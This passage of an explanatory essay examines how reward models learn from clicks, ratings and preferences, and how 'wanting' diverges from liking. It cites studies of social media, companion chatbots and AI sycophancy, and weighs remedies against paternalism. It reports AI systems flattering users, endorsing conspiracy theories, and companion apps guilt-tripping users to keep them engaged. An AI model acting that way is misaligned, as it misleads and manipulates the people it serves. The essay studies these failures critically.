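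The second step usually relies on the same logistic rule as the snack example. If people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score A one point higher, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is 0.73. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that inverse reinforcement learning and the training of chatbots on human feedback both rely on the assumption that people approximately maximize a reward. The developers of many recommender systems likewise assume that people find an item rewarding if they engage with it. The formula works equally well whether people picked A because they craved it, enjoyed it or thought it was true, so the meaning of the score depends on what the developers recorded in the first step.

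| Signal | What it mostly records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and time spent | A mixture of "wanting", habit and enjoyment | It rises when people find it hard to stop |
| Return visits | A choice to come back, made away from the content | A notification can trigger "wanting" |
| Thumbs-up | Liking for an answer, or approval of it, just after reading | Flattery earns it too |
| Careful comparison of two answers | Considered judgment of a single exchange | It misses effects that take weeks |
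| Survey on what people want to see | Considered judgment of the content | People may endorse their own prejudices |
| Limits that people set in advance | Considered desire about their future use | People may not foresee that they need a limit |

### When longer sessions make people worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media company to a party host. The host sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

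Their model gives each user an impulsive part and a planning part. After each post or video, the impulsive part wants another with probability p, and if it does, the user carries on automatically. Otherwise the planning part decides. It continues to get something out of the session with probability q after each item, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. An item is worth v to the planning part while it is still interested, and the time spent on each item always costs W, the value of doing something else. This gives two formulas:

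expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user is glad of, and the second covers the rest, when she would rather have stopped. If the expected benefit is negative, the planning part doesn't open the app. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
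|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| Hard to put down | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Harder to put down | 10/11 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| Slightly harder still | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The sessions in the second and fourth rows are the same length, but the user gets a benefit of 20 in one and nothing in the other. A company that sees only session length can't tell these cases apart. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, its figures will improve steadily until the user suddenly quits, as some of the heaviest social media users do.

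Content that is harder to put down can be better for the user. Suppose that as p rises from 0 to 1, the value of each item rises from 2 to 3. The user then benefits most when p is about 0.68, with sessions of about 12 items and a benefit of 14.7. A company that maximized session length would push p to about 0.95, where sessions last about 30 items and the benefit is zero again.

The company in this model wants to make its users happy, but fails because it takes their behavior as evidence of what they want. Real companies may have worse motives. In March 2026 a US court found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. But if Kleinberg and colleagues are right, removing the profit motive wouldn't solve the problem.

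The impulsive part of the user resembles "wanting", though the model doesn't depend on any particular psychology. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the planning part's preferences as the person's actual preferences, a welfare criterion they assume without arguing for it.

They also assume that only the planning part decides whether to open the app, which makes return visits a much better signal than session length. This seems too optimistic. A phone notification may be a cue like the packet on the smoker's kitchen table, so that the impulsive part opens the app too. If their assumption holds, the rise in retention at Chai Research is good evidence that users valued the chatbots more. But if cues can bring people back, the rise might show only that users "wanted" the chatbots more.

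### Evidence from social media

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults for an experiment that tested, among other things, whether people would pay for limits on their phone use (*Digital addiction*, 2026). Participants installed an app that measured how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. Over the three weeks of payments, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit.

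Other participants received a tool that let them set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 89% did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. This suggests that they didn't trust themselves to stick to their plans without it.

Allcott and colleagues combine these results with an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spent on the apps, or 48 minutes a day. A reward model that counted every minute as a benefit would therefore include a lot of time that people would have preferred to spend differently. *Digital Addiction* (2021), the original paper on the experiment, adds that people are only partly aware of these problems, so the amount they will pay for a limit may understate how much they need one.

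The payments improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety, so the experiment doesn't show that the excess use made people unhappy. Nearly a third of the use was too much if the criterion is considered desire, but there is little evidence that it was too much if the criterion is pleasure. The reductions lasted at most six weeks, so slower effects may not have had time to appear.

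Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what people engage with to what they say they want. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. Participants saw both sets in mixed order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

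Twitter users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. The algorithm also selected angrier tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets.

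Engagement has some value as a signal, since the algorithm did a little better than the order of posting. For political tweets, though, engagement went against people's own judgment. Milli and colleagues didn't measure "wanting", and people may reply to an infuriating tweet because they think somebody ought to. Those replies would still be poor evidence for a reward model that people want more such tweets.

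### A chatbot that people liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o. These ratings seem to be better evidence of a user's welfare than clicks, because the user has read the answer and decided whether to approve of it. The new version nevertheless flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

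OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.5. If ratings have half the weight of the main signal, the honest answer wins by 1.0 to 0.85. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.1 to 1.0. Giving slightly too much weight to a signal that favors flattery can therefore reward it even if nobody decided that flattery is good.

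Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

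There is better evidence that the problem isn't limited to one model. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or lead her to judge or act in ways that don't reflect her own values. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

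Explicitly training a reward model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers helped only partly. The one Sharma and colleagues tested still sometimes preferred the more disempowering of two responses. They suggest that short-term preferences may be the wrong thing to train on, but point out that some people may simply like to defer to someone else. In that case the ratings would be accurate, and the objection would have to be to what people want.

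In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it. Those users would have rated the message quite differently before and after sending it, even if only a few minutes had passed.

### Companions that people miss but like less

Chatbots that behave like friends provide the closest test so far of whether "wanting" and liking diverge in people's use of AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this direction in different amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to extremely warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every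 weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had become slightly bored with the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Yet people who talked to the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Compared with the cold versions, a month of talking to the warm ones had no measurable benefit for loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

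Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from liking. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because these participants grew sadder at parting while their liking fell. But sadness rose for 68% of all participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, we would expect 28% (0.68 × 0.41) to show both, which is more than the 23% observed.

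The random assignment provides better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more developed the pattern. Among people who also talked about emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11. But sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of "wanting", which doesn't require a feeling of loss. Most of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access to the chatbot.

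The results are a clear reason not to train on first impressions, which exaggerated how much people would like the warm versions later. But even in the twentieth session, people found the warm versions a little more engaging. A developer who maximized liking over a month would therefore still have picked a warm one, although there was no sign that it improved anyone's well-being.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of companion apps predicts lower well-being, and that less contact with other people accounts for the link. This could mean that companions crowd out friends, or that people whose friendships are fading turn to companions. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that the effects depend on who uses the apps and how.

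*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming, so people don't seem to become hooked on every companion they try. The paper also describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which tried to keep users from leaving by making them feel guilty or suggesting they would miss something. These tactics increased engagement. A reward model trained on conversation length would learn to reward them, even though making people feel guilty is unlikely to make them enjoy a conversation.

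The last of the four steps makes all of this harder to correct. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot increased people's interest in future AI companionship, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. If a company trained its next model on these people's preferences, it would be measuring tastes that its previous model had helped create. Social media algorithms can similarly influence which accounts people follow, so comparing an algorithm's choices with recent posts from those accounts may underestimate its effect.

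### Ways to correct the signal

In 2016, Kaj Sotala argued that a machine trying to learn human values should distinguish wanting from liking, because things that people both want and like seem more important than things they only want. He therefore focused on liking and left out wanting without liking, which he thought might be closer to a compulsion. He called this focus a preliminary conjecture. He proposed that the machine first learn what a person finds rewarding, including food, emotions and moral feelings. It would then map how positive or negative each concept is to that person and use the map to rank possible outcomes.

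It was a good conjecture, since it would exclude the smoker's craving and the chatbot that makes people feel guilty for leaving. But liking alone isn't enough, because people enjoy flattery, and users liked the flattering version of ChatGPT. Later proposals therefore try to correct the signal in other ways.

In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman proposed that a program should look for the preferences that best explain people's choices, while allowing that people may be inconsistently impatient or have false beliefs. The estimate by Allcott and colleagues is a simple version of this. They attribute 48 minutes of daily use, or 31%, to self-control problems. That implies people spend about 155 minutes a day on the apps and would spend about 107 without those problems.

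If a program's list of biases leaves out an important one, the program will count that bias's effects as preferences, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. Learning the biases from behavior as well doesn't solve this, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior can't separate biases from goals without further assumptions. People also differ too much for an average correction to work well. In the phone experiment, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. Subtracting the average of 48 minutes from everyone would be too much for the first group and too little for the second.

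A company could train its reward model partly on what people say they enjoyed, regretted or want more of. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking about 20 tweets per person and selecting the ten that each person said they most wanted to see. These selections were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because they removed tweets from the other political side and hostility toward the reader's own side. They kept about as much hostility toward the other side. When the researchers broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet, they removed much of the hostility without showing people more from their own side, but the selection then depended partly on the researchers' judgment.

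People also answer surveys far less often than they click, so the system has to guess most of the answers from behavior, which brings back some of the original problem. Regret is especially unreliable when someone's beliefs have changed. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users came to believe claims Claude had endorsed, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, and appeared to act on them. Most said they still believed the claims and expressed no regret. A reward model trained to avoid regret would have missed the worst conversations in the study.

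**Infer some values from others.** People rarely get the chance to show what they think about most things. De Font-Reaulx has never run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone could guess that he wouldn't want one there, because he presumably values his health. He proposes that a program should make such inferences explicitly. The value of an outcome is what it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes, as far as the person knows, to other things she values:

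V(o) = r(o) + Σ V(x) × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)]

The following example simplifies de Font-Reaulx's formula by treating the absence of each x as worth 0. Suppose a man gets a pleasure worth 1 from smoking and regards serious illness as worth −10. If he thinks that smoking raises his chance of illness by one percentage point, smoking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to him. If the true figure is 30 points, smoking is worth 1 − 3 = −2. A program that knew both his values and the facts could work out that, by his own standards, he would be better off quitting. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the program should help him smoke anyway.

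This approach is promising for people who are mistaken about facts. It works less well for the smoker who knows the facts and still craves a cigarette, because her craving doesn't serve any other value. A program built to find a reason for every action might wrongly infer that she cares a great deal about smoking breaks. A better program would detect that smoking conflicts with almost everything else she cares about, and treat this as evidence of "wanting".

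Brain data can distinguish between some explanations of the same choice. Zhu suggests that recordings could also identify when a person's choices depart from her long-run preferences, because her reaction to a cue is brief and she may describe it badly afterward. But he warns that a system trained to maximize activity in the brain's reward regions might encourage whatever gives people a quick reward. A reward model's internal score has the same limitation, so its designers need a separate argument that it measures what is good for anyone. Brain data would also be hard to collect, since few people would wear a scanner to use a chatbot.

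Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the goal. They think people construct many preferences on the spot from their values and reasons, and that preferences change with the setting. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A good assistant, like a good doctor or librarian, wouldn't flatter someone merely because she enjoys it, and it could understand why without a theory of her welfare.

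This approach works well for flattery but much less well for questions the assistant's role doesn't settle. People may agree that an assistant shouldn't lie and still disagree about whether it should be someone's closest friend. Li (2026) adds in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that negotiating norms takes time and resources that some communities lack, so the process could increase existing inequalities.

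*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems aim at human flourishing itself. The group includes Morten Kringelbach, who has worked with Berridge on pleasure, and researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They take flourishing to include health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships, and accept that it differs between people and cultures. They hope that a system with this aim would avoid flattery without a separate rule against it. Such a system might tell a lonely user to call her sister, even if she would have rated another hour of chat more highly. But it would need a way to recognize flourishing in a particular person, and the evidence that flourishing is a single thing with its own mechanism is still weak.

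### The case against correcting people

Each of these remedies lets a designer discount some of what people do or say, and the designer may be wrong. About 42% of the participants in the phone experiment didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs all American social media users a total of roughly $20 billion a year. But they cite estimates that a single platform gives those users benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion, so a designer who considered only the overuse could easily do more harm than good.

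Being right about someone's welfare also doesn't settle whether an AI should override her judgment. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that replaces a user's judgments with its own risks disempowering her, even if it means well. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could become paternalistic if a system had hidden values and nudged everyone toward them. A company allowed to decide which of its customers' choices are mistakes also has a financial incentive not to count the profitable ones.

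Supporters of correction can reply that refusing to correct anything isn't neutral. A feed has to put some post first, and ranking posts by how long people look at them favors a user's urge to keep scrolling over their intention to sleep. They are right that designers must choose some criterion, but it doesn't follow that designers should choose flourishing or would be good at recognizing it.

A better reply is that people can do most of the correcting themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has agreed to from goals that somebody else imposes. Some people could ask for a system that simply follows instructions, and others for one that helps them keep to their long-term plans. For example, participants in the phone experiment chose their own time limits for Instagram, and because a limit took effect the following day, they set it when they weren't in the middle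 of scrolling. The smoker could similarly tell an assistant in the morning not to order cigarettes for her that evening, whatever she says then.

But agreement depends on how someone asks for it. The researchers helped participants choose limits that matched their stated goals, and they think merely offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. A company that wanted to protect its revenue could hide the same tool in a menu, then cite low use as evidence that hardly anyone wanted it.

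Sotala suggested a more general safeguard, in which the system checks whether a person, given her present values, would approve of what it is about to do. If she would object to a machine rewriting her brain to make her easier to please, the machine mustn't do it. The same test would rule out gradually training her to prefer a chatbot to her friends, but only if the machine applied it before she had changed, because after a month of warm conversations she might approve. So a system should probably ask people early what they want from it, record their answers, and bring up any large change with them instead of silently adjusting to it.

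Even this won't protect someone who has come to believe that a chatbot is helping her expose a conspiracy, because she would approve of its help and feel no regret. For people in an acute crisis, Sharma and colleagues think immediate safety should come before empowerment. That seems right, and most people already accept such paternalism from a doctor or a friend. It is much harder to justify for an office worker who would rather spend her evening on Instagram than with a book and still says so the next morning.
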